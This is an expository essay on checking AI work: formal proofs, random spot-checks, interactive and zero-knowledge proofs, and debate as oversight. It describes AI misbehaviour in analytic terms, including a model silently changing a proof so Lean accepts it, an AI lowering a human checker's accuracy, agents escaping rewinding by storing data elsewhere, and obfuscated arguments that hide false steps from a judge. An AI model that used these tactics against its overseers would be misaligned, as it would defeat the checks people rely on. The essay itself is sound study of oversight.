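Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee recalls that a senior colleague in mathematics tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

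#### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A result may have a Lean proof that doesn't match the paper it comes with. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

In one example, a written proof that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1 wrongly factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The theorem is still true, because the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the written proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

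They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, F:

‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ C · ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁴

Here N⁻¹ undoes a certain kind of differentiation, and the Cᵏ norm measures the size of a function and its first k derivatives. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 derivatives of F, which makes it weaker because it doesn't cover a function whose fifth extra derivative is huge. Elsewhere, both the bound and the method of proof are different.

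The Navier–Stokes theorem may still be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma about m + 4 derivatives in her own work can't rely on the Lean proof for it, because Lean never checked that lemma.

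This happens because an AI whose only goal is to produce something that Lean accepts will keep changing the proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing rewards it for staying close to the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. Their argument concerns every possible text, so I would not draw too much from it. For the lemma, ChatGPT pointed out the mismatch in under four minutes, although they describe checking such things by hand as very time-consuming.

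A mismatch between the formal theorem and the public claim is more serious. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of another of Clay's million-dollar problems. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, then argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which Clay's official description specifically excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. Roughly, the proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but establishes little about what that limit is like.

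Woit is openly hostile to OpenAI's publicity, but readers can check his point against Clay's text without following any of the 1,147-page proof. They do need enough physics to see why the weaker statement is weaker. The Lean checker could not have exposed the problem because the press release was not part of its input.

### Do people know a theorem if nobody can follow its proof?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, too many for a person to work through. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether mathematicians really knew the theorem. They could read through an ordinary proof and see that it worked, but for this one they had to rely on evidence that a computer had run correctly, which is closer to relying on an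 experiment.

Tymoczko thought that accepting the theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof, though he didn't doubt the theorem itself. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon, who at first proved his results in the usual way and later just reported that he had verified them. Eventually the other Martians accepted "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was the same kind of argument, although people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon.

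Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. Mathematicians had always relied on memory and written notes, which can go wrong, and computers gave them another way to check. I find this convincing as an explanation of how people can know that a theorem is true without surveying its proof, but a computer check doesn't give them the understanding they would have got by surveying it.

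In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. People then had to trust only a small checker that many others had used for other proofs, instead of Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs. They still relied on a computer, but anyone could run the check again on a different machine. Simon's colleagues had no such check, and readers of the OpenAI manuscripts without Lean proofs are closer to their position, at least where experts can't read the manuscripts.

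One of these results is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said it had simplified his own work by removing some technical complications, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. Nobody had verified it yet, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. The same summary reports that researchers verified the proof within about a week.

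Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said mathematicians need to know both that something is true and why. A verified answer without reasons would be more useful to the vault's owner than to Caraiani, provided someone could state the owner's question formally.

### Guaranteed safe AI

To prove that an AI will not harm anyone, people would need a formal statement about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes to get one by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification describes which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof, or a comparable guarantee such as a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the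 model describes.

Suppose an AI chooses insulin doses for a woman with diabetes. The world model is that one unit of insulin lowers her blood sugar by between 1 and 3 points, and that food can only raise it. The specification is that her blood sugar, G, must never drop below 4. If the AI gives a dose of u units, her blood sugar will be at least G − 3u, so a verifier can prove that the AI is safe if it always keeps to

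u ≤ (G − 4) / 3

If her blood sugar is 10, it can give at most 2 units of insulin, which would lower her to 4 in the worst case. Then she goes for a long run, which makes insulin work better, and each unit lowers her blood sugar by 4 points instead of at most 3. She drops to 2, which is dangerous. The proof was correct, but the model left out the effect of running on insulin.

This is the most serious objection to the proposal, and it gets stronger as the AI's task gets bigger. Doctors know a lot about insulin, but nobody has a model of how an economy or an election would respond to a very capable AI, let alone a model good enough to use in a proof.

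Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to describe everything. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the AI. Where possible, the model should be cautious and allow for more possibilities than will really occur. In the example, the doctors could assume that a unit lowers blood sugar by up to 5 points. The AI could then give at most 1.2 units at a reading of 10, and the woman could go running. But if each unit lowers her blood sugar by only 1 point that day, she drops only to 8.8 and the treatment hardly works. A more cautious model would allow even less insulin, and with enough caution the only provably safe dose is zero.

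They also allow several world models, or a probability distribution over them, and a guarantee that only limits the chance of harm. This is more realistic, but the limit is only as reliable as the models. If a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most ε when the model is adequate, and the chance that the model is inadequate is δ, then the overall chance of a violation is at most ε + δ. Even if ε is one in a billion, people can only be sure that the risk is no more than about 1 per cent if there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important. People have to estimate δ by comparing the model's predictions with what happens.

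Experience may also be a poor guide to δ when a capable AI chooses the plans. The woman with diabetes went running without intending to make the model fail, but an AI that searches thousands of plans for a provably safe one will tend to find the places where the model is wrong, just as the search in the SmartVault could find ways to fool the cameras.

A separate objection is that nobody has a formal definition of harm to use in the specification. A narrow question like "is she alive?" is easier to write down than "is she happy?", but someone still has to define "alive" in the world model's terms. This is hard if the model describes atoms. If the capture-the-flag experiment is any guide, people would often miss mistakes in the definition.

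It may also be impractical to prove anything useful about a large neural network's own computations. One way around this is to have the network attach a proof to each plan, much as a supplier attaches one to a packet filter. The verifier then checks the plan and can ignore the network. This part of the proposal looks much more practical in 2026 than it did in 2024, because AI systems now write long formal proofs that people could not have written as quickly. They may also help to write world models and specifications. But a proof checker can't compare a world model with the world. For now, the best candidates are systems like the insulin pump, whose surroundings people already know how to measure.

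## How can a few checks justify accepting a claim too long to read?

A proof checker such as Lean's goes through every step of a proof. A person can't check a million steps, and may have time for only a few. For some claims, a few checks are enough, as long as the person picks them at random and the AI can't predict them.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose an AI multiplies two large grids of numbers, the matrices A and B, and reports the answer C. If each grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, working out C again in the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test:

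1. Toss a coin for each column of C and write the results as a list t of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by t, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t and compare the two answers.

This takes about three million multiplications. The two answers always agree if C is right, and they disagree at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product AB has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI's answer, C, has 13 instead of 12. If the coin flips give t = (1, 1), multiplying t by B and then by A gives (10, 22), while multiplying t by C gives (10, 23). The results differ, which reveals the mistake. If the flips give t = (1, 0), both results are (4, 10), because the column containing the mistake is multiplied by zero.

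The same reasoning works for any size. Let D = AB − C, so that D contains the AI's errors, and suppose the entry in row j and column k is not zero. The j-th number in Dt is then

(terms from the other columns) + D_jk · t_k

Whatever the other coins show, changing t_k from 0 to 1 changes this number, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A wrong C therefore passes a single test with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes 20 independent tests is at most about one in a million, and together those tests take only about 6 per cent of the work of multiplying A by B.

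Spot-checking entries of C would be almost useless, since there are a million of them and only one may be wrong. Freivalds' test works because it mixes the entries together, so that one mistake affects half of all possible tests. The AI must hand over C before anyone tosses the coins. In a two-column example, if it knew that t would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column and still pass.

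### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the verifier can also question the prover. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. To test her claim, he puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers are therefore strong evidence that the colours differ, although he still can't see the difference.

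Interactive proofs can establish far more than this. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that they exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. His method turns the problem into polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ − 2x + 5. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so if the verifier picks one of a million points at random, a false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the correct one there. As in Freivalds' test, a single error changes the results of so many possible checks that a random check is likely to catch it.

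Shamir's prover may need unlimited computing power, but later researchers found versions for provers with realistic limits. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained what they call self-proving models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed verifier. For example, a model can prove that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6 by showing that 6 divides both and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The verifier's soundness holds against every prover, regardless of how the model was trained. Training affects only how often the model proves its true answers, which its developers measure as an average over typical questions.

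### When the person checking makes mistakes

These results assume that the verifier is a program that carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the program with a person who can make mistakes. The AI makes a claim and has to stick to it, while the person asks for details and checks them one at a time. The AI can adapt each answer to everything that has happened so far.

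Let q be an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. Let c be a lower bound on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim gets through every time the person slips. It then fails only when the person does the check properly and the check exposes the fault, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). So a false claim passes with probability at most

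1 − c(1 − q)

If someone gets Freivalds' test right 90 per cent of the time, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The person keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1. Each pass divides the score by the bound 1 − c(1 − q), which raises it, and any failure ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. If δ is 0.05, the score has to reach 20. If the bound is 0.55, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.82, so five passes bring it to 19.9 and a sixth is enough. The person can also ask the AI to explain something, but an explanation alone doesn't raise the score.

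False claims rarely get through, and treating the score as money shows why. A gambler starts with £1 and bets all of it in every round. If the claim is false, she has at most a 0.55 chance each round of multiplying her money by 1/0.55, and otherwise she loses everything. Since 0.55 × 1/0.55 = 1, she can't expect to gain from any round, so her average holdings never rise above £1. If she could reach £20 more than one time in 20 and stop there, her average would be more than £1. So a false claim reaches a score of 20 with probability at most 1/20, and in general reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This bound holds even if the AI changes its strategy and the person stops as soon as the score is high enough.

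The probability that a claim with a score of 20 is true also depends on how often the AI makes false claims. If almost everything it says is false, many of the claims that people accept will be false, so a score of 20 doesn't mean that a claim is 95 per cent likely to be true.

### A conference schedule

In the paper's main example, an AI draws up a conference schedule and says that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements for this to be true, including that rooms are free when sessions need them and that no speaker has to be in two places at once. She then picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with her own records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, no answer from the AI can satisfy the requirement about speakers.

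Zhang and colleagues work through a schedule with 100 requirements. The figures below, which are not theirs, apply their formulas to a schedule with 20 requirements. The AI's version breaks one of them. A random draw misses the broken requirement 19 times out of 20, so q is 0.95. As before, δ is 0.05.

An organiser who never makes mistakes needs 59 passes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. If she does each check correctly with probability 0.9, the false-pass bound rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.955 and she needs 66. A bigger problem than the seven extra passes is that she may reject a good schedule. She is sure to accept one only if she does all 66 checks correctly, which has a probability of 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1 per cent. Her chance of accepting it may be higher, since some mistakes might do no harm, but this lower bound assumes that the AI always supplies the right records.

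The table compares this with other kinds of check, including one that exposes a fault half the time, as Freivalds' test does.

| Chance that a correct check misses the fault (q) | Chance that the person does it correctly (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 66 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 60 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 | 53% |
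| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | 95% |

A check has to be revealing enough that a few passes suffice, and easy enough that the person makes no mistakes in doing them. With only one of these qualities, the guarantee reaches only a little over half.

The organiser could look at all 20 requirements once, which is less work than 59 random draws. She would then miss the conflict only if she misread that one comparison, so at c = 0.9 the risk of missing it could be as high as 10 per cent. A good schedule would be guaranteed only about a 12 per cent chance of passing without a false alarm. In real life she would look again before throwing out a schedule over one apparent conflict, but in the paper's procedure the first failure is final. A rule that allowed second looks would probably accept many more good schedules, but it would need its own proof that bad ones don't get through.

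With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, Zhang and colleagues find that the organiser needs 332 passes. They also let her follow up on anything suspicious, as long as she still draws from the full list with a fixed probability each time and the AI can't tell which questions are random. But follow-up questions add no guaranteed evidence, so if only a fifth of her questions are random draws, she needs 1,663 passes.

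#### How easy is an easy check?

Splitting a task into smaller checks can help a person who would make mistakes doing it all at once. In another of the paper's examples, someone can either multiply two 20 × 20 matrices once or spend the same effort on five Freivalds tests. Multiplying the matrices correctly would expose any error, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the person does so only about 94 per cent of the time, which leaves a 6 per cent risk of accepting a wrong answer. The five tests reduce that risk to about 3 per cent and still accept a right answer at least 91 per cent of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the figures for mental effort themselves. If multiplying the matrices takes half the effort they assume, doing it once meets both targets and is more likely to accept a right answer.

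Nobody has measured c for people doing checks like these, and an average from an experiment would not be enough, because the proof needs a value of c that holds in every round, whatever the AI does. An AI could lower c by giving accurate answers in a form that is hard to read. Suppose the organiser with 20 requirements assumes that c is 0.9 and stops after 66 passes. If the AI's presentation has actually lowered c to 0.5, the bound on her risk of accepting a bad schedule is about 19 per cent instead of 5.

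#### Simulations with AI verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second AI plays the verifier and can accept an answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. They compared accepted answers that the first AI had never changed with all the other answers.

The results are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 hard science questions from GPQA Diamond, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its answers. Of the answers Haiku accepted unchanged, 93.5 per cent were correct, compared with 51.1 per cent of the rest. A pair of GPT models showed a similar gap, but the gap for a Gemini pair was small enough that it could be due to chance. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted unchanged 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25 per cent of its right ones. GPT-5.5 and its verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better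 on the same questions, with Gemini accepting 74 per cent of right answers and 37 per cent of wrong ones.

When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on the science questions, Haiku accepted the answer in 6 per cent of runs. The rate was 9 per cent when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, though the difference could easily be chance.

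None of this tests the theorems, because the verifiers could ask any questions and kept no score. But Haiku's record on the harder exam is a good reason to keep one. A verifier that doesn't know enough to check an answer can still ask questions about it, and if it finds no problem, that may be very little evidence that the answer is correct.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The organiser can settle each requirement by comparing two times, but many claims about an AI's work depend on questions that only a person can judge. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a long legal contract written by an AI, where somebody has to judge whether each passage is right. Reading all of it would take too much of an expert's time, so they want a verifier that consults the expert about only a few passages.

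They model the expert as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The whole task is then a known procedure that sometimes asks the oracle a question and uses the answer. In this model human judgement can't be mistaken, because it defines the right answer. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the person checks facts that hold independently of her judgement, and that she may get them wrong.

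Shamir's result doesn't carry over to procedures with an oracle, such as a human expert. His method needs a formula for every step so that it can turn the steps into polynomials and spread any error. An expert's view of clause 417 has no known formula, and it implies nothing about her view of clause 418. If the AI misreports her opinion of one clause, the error affects only that clause. A proof method relativises if it works with any oracle. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

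Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that efficient proofs of this kind can't exist for every procedure that uses an oracle. For example, suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, and the AI is lying about one. A verifier who asks the expert about 50 clauses chosen at random has a 5 per cent chance of including that clause. To be nearly certain of including it, the verifier has to ask about nearly all of them.

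Chen and her co-authors want to check claims from a single untrusted AI. Another approach, debate, adds a second AI to argue the other side, but it assumes that one of the two is truthful.

### Robust computations

They restrict the task to ε-robust computations, meaning those whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A false result then requires many false answers, and checking the answers to random questions can reveal them.

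Suppose a company will change its policy if most of 10,000 complaints are justified. An expert who read them all would find 4,000 justified, but the AI reports a majority. To reach a majority, the AI has to misreport at least 1,001 of the expert's judgements, which is more than a tenth, so ε is 0.1. If the verifier checks 20 judgements at random, the chance of missing every false one is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

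A simple poll would work here too. The protocol is more useful when the procedure is complicated and later questions depend on earlier answers. The most economical version with a robust computation works like this:

1. The AI runs the whole procedure and writes down every question to the oracle with its answer. It then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
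2. The AI proves that the list matches the fingerprint, and that the procedure, using those answers, gives the claimed result. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so a classical method works. Joe Kilian published a suitable one in 1992.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI reveals them. The verifier puts the same questions to the real oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

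The number of questions for the expert depends on ε, not on the length of the task. If the company had ten million complaints with the same proportions, 20 questions would still be enough for one run. Chen and her co-authors prove that a false result gets through a run at most half the time, so ten separate runs, with 200 questions in all, bring the risk below one in a thousand. The proof assumes the AI can't break the cryptography. They also have versions that hold against an AI with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work.

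They acknowledge that it is an open question whether real tasks are robust. They argue that many should be, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on one person's answer to one question isn't very reliable. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This method doesn't seem to help with their own contract. Suppose five experts judge each of the 1,000 clauses, which gives 5,000 answers. Changing two answers never reverses the result, but changing three can, by turning the verdict on a bad clause from bad to good. So ε is 2/5,000, and the verifier has to check 2/ε = 5,000 answers, which is all of them. "Nothing in here is dangerous" has the same form as "every clause is acceptable", so the method may be least useful for the safety claims that people care about most.

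Step 3 also relies on the expert being consistent. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a tired expert may not. An honest AI that has to predict her judgements will get some wrong. If it predicts 98 per cent of them correctly, it has about a 67 per cent chance of being right on all 20 comparisons.

Another protocol by Chen and colleagues doesn't require robustness, and its verifier asks the oracle only one question. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, and a database can be encoded as one. But the verifier usually asks for the polynomial's value at a random point, which may not correspond to any entry in the database. An encoded database can still return a value for such a point, while an expert would have no idea what the point meant.

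### Rewinding the AI

The fingerprint in step 1 stops the AI from making up its answers as it goes along. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, achieve the same thing by saving a copy of the AI's state. The verifier asks about one entry in the list, restores the saved copy and asks about another. The restored AI has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. Its answers are therefore the same as if it had written them all down in advance. People who run an AI on their own machines can save and restore its state in this way.

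This removes the need for cryptography. Guan and colleagues prove that a false result passes one run with probability at most 1/3, even if the AI has unlimited computing power, and the number of questions for the oracle is still proportional to 1/ε. They regard cryptographic assumptions as a growing risk, partly because AI recently found results, still under review, that if correct would give a much faster attack on a widely used kind of encryption.

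The guarantee fails if the AI can store anything that rewinding doesn't erase. An agent that can save a file on another computer, or leave a message for another agent, could find out what the verifier has already asked. Working agents often have internet access, so the method suits a model that its developers have isolated.

The protocol was tested on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that takes six pixels of a picture and predicts whether they come from, for example, a 7. It is right about 59 per cent of the time. The procedure runs the classifier on up to 67 million different sets of six pixels from one picture and takes the majority answer. However many sets there were, the verifier needed about 76 questions, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. For the largest runs, the AI's side of the protocol took about 60 times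 as long as the procedure itself.

This shows that the protocol runs and what it requires, but not that this task needed it. The researchers chose pictures with a clear majority, and changing the result typically meant changing about 30 per cent of the answers. With a margin that wide, a standard sampling formula gives about 150 random questions for the same level of certainty, without a prover. A better test would be a task with a long chain of judgements, each depending on earlier ones.

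### Checking without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the person who needs the guarantee has no right to see the evidence for it. An AI may conclude from a roofer's medical records that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer needs to know that the conclusion is sound, but she shouldn't have to hand over the records. An interactive proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. The colour-blind man's test has this property, because he already knows whether he swapped the balls and learns only that his friend can tell them apart.

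Such proofs exist for a wide range of ordinary computations. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that not every computation that relies on an oracle, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, has one. This holds even if the verifier can spend as long on the task as the AI does, and adding a second AI to argue the other side doesn't help.

Their proof is easiest to follow with an example. A drug company's AI says it has found a molecule that passes every test, but it won't reveal which one. A cheating AI could pick a molecule at random and behave exactly as if it had passed. A potential partner who never sends the AI's molecule to the laboratory would see the same things in both cases, so he couldn't tell an honest AI from a cheat. If he can reliably reject cheats, he must be testing the right molecule when the AI is honest, which means he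 knows what it is and it is no longer a secret.

The laboratory can solve this problem by signing its results. A digital signature, which nobody else can forge, shows that the laboratory gave a particular answer to a particular question. The AI collects the signed results, keeps them secret, and proves in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed results that support its conclusion. This claim is an ordinary mathematical statement about signatures and no longer refers to the oracle, so classical methods work again. Chiesa and colleagues point out that this also lets people efficiently check non-robust computations with a single AI.

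The 1,000-clause contract could therefore be checked this way, but an expert would have to sign 1,000 judgements. This would spare the client from reading the contract without reducing the expert's work. The method makes more sense for a laboratory whose machines can sign results automatically, or for judgements that doctors have to make anyway. The client also has to trust the signer to answer honestly and keep the signing key safe.

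### What the verifier has to know already

All these methods require a description of the task. The organiser has her list of requirements, and the contract's reader knows that the contract is acceptable if every clause is. In the rewinding protocol, the verifier generally has to read the whole procedure once beforehand, but can then check any number of results. Chen and colleagues say that their verifier can specify the computation it needs but is too weak to carry it out. They leave open what to do when people have no description of the task, a problem they connect with training an AI to do things that people can't do themselves.

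The SmartVault's owner is in this position. She has no list of smaller questions whose answers would settle whether a plan keeps the diamond safe. Checking a few of the plan's movements at random wouldn't help, because no expert could say what those movements should be. The AI's predictor may contain information about what the plan does to the diamond, but Zhang and colleagues state that their protocol gives people no way to extract it.

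## What does a second AI arguing the other side add?

The SmartVault's owner can't list the smaller questions that would settle whether her diamond is safe. In a debate, two AIs look for them on her behalf. One makes a claim, the other attacks it, and they argue until they reach a point small enough for a person to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs this way, by rewarding whichever one wins.

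### One path through a large argument

In the simplest version, both AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. Suppose the person asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first AI, says Alaska, and Bob, the second, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of the AIs no longer expects to change the person's mind, not when the person feels sure, because she may have felt sure after each of the last three statements.

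Everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali would form a tree, with an answer at the top, reasons below it, objections below those, and so on. A debate follows only one path down the tree. That path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters choose their best move at every step. Similarly, a weak Go player can watch one game between two experts and get a fair idea of who is better.

A path can settle a numerical claim exactly. There are six prime numbers from 1 to 16, but Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

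| Range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up in each round and, at the end, whether 15 is prime. A range of a million numbers would take only 20 rounds. If Alice had said six at the start and counted honestly, Bob would have had no half with a false count to pick.

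Irving and his co-authors prove that debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, as Shamir's interactive proofs can. The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Bob needs a lot of it, because he can't tell which half contains the lie without counting the primes himself. Their hope for debate between real AIs with human judges depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true.

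The debate also has to end at something the judge can see for herself. Two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if she can't see the coin. If the vault's AIs argue about whether the camera feed is genuine, the owner needs a way to check it that neither of them controls.

### Finding the bad clause

A second AI makes the most difference when only a person can say what is right. In the example of the contract with 1,000 clauses, checking a single AI meant asking the expert about nearly all of them. Bob can read all 1,000, predict what the expert would think of each, and name clause 417 as bad. The expert then reads only that clause. Alice loses if it is bad, and Bob loses if it is fine. Unlike Shamir's method, this needs no formula for the expert's judgement, because Bob points to the bad clause itself.

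*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned this into a theorem. With high probability, an honest Alice wins if the claim is true and an honest Bob wins if it is false, whatever the other debater does. The honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The AIs can consult their own predictions of human judgement as often as they like, and the number of questions they put to a person doesn't grow with the length of the task.

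The theorem needs one of the two to be honest. If Alice lies and Bob says nothing, the bad contract is accepted. Bob has a reason to speak up, since he wins by exposing her, but whether he does depends on how well his training worked. His willingness to object matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have people trust Alice's answer, with no human judge, unless Bob objects.

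### Twenty-three bits

How much of a debate does the judge have to read? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, answer this for circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Each gate takes in two bits and puts out one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. For a circuit with s gates, the debate runs like this:

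1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, looks up the gate's value and its two inputs, and checks them.

Writing the number of one gate among s takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more, so

bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates (a little over a million), the judge reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to that maximum.

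A small circuit shows why Alice can't hide a wrong answer. Suppose it computes (a AND b) OR c, where a and b are 1 and c is 0. The right output is 1, but Alice says 0. She can write 1 for the AND gate, which makes her 0 for the OR gate wrong, or she can write 0 for the AND gate, which is wrong because both of its inputs are 1. A bigger circuit gives her more places to put the error, but at least one gate must still be wrong. If she has written every value correctly, any gate that Bob names will pass.

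This can't be improved much. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, which is 20 for an input of about a million bits.

The result relies on strong assumptions. The model allows both debaters unlimited computing power, although for a circuit they only need to be able to run it. The judge knows the circuit and never makes a mistake. The bound counts only what she reads, not the million values Alice writes. In a real dispute, the judge might have to read a contract clause instead of three bits, which takes longer, and she could misread it.

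### Obfuscated arguments

Bob's job is easy when Alice has written out every step. When they walk down a tree, she states only a few claims at a time, and he has to know which one contains the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that he may have no way of knowing. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often argue for a wrong answer in a way that made the fatal error very hard to locate. This is called an obfuscated argument, a false argument split into so many plausible steps that even a capable opponent can't find the flawed one.

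Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody is known to have found them. Suppose Alice says it is prime. She argues that it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. Whichever he picks, she splits that range in two again. After about a thousand rounds they would reach a single number, and the judge could check it by division. To reach a factor by guessing, Bob would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

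Bob can honestly say only that one of Alice's steps must be wrong, and Alice can make the same claim about his proof that the quick test works. The judge then has two long arguments, and almost any step she checks in either will be correct. The arguments differ only in that Alice's has one or two wrong steps.

Barnes and Christiano admit that this trick would probably fail, because Bob could explain that factors are very hard to find, while a mistake in a short proof would probably have turned up by now. They had more trouble telling honest arguments from dishonest ones in physics. In their method for building a dishonest argument, the debater starts with a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. She argues that this sub-claim supports the answer, then supports the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds,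 she is either defending something true or has collected many false claims to build on.

So Bob can be as able as Alice and still lose, because identifying a false step is harder than writing a plausible one without knowing whether it is true. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be confident that an answer is wrong without being able to say which step is wrong. She would also find it hard to convince a judge who hasn't solved any.

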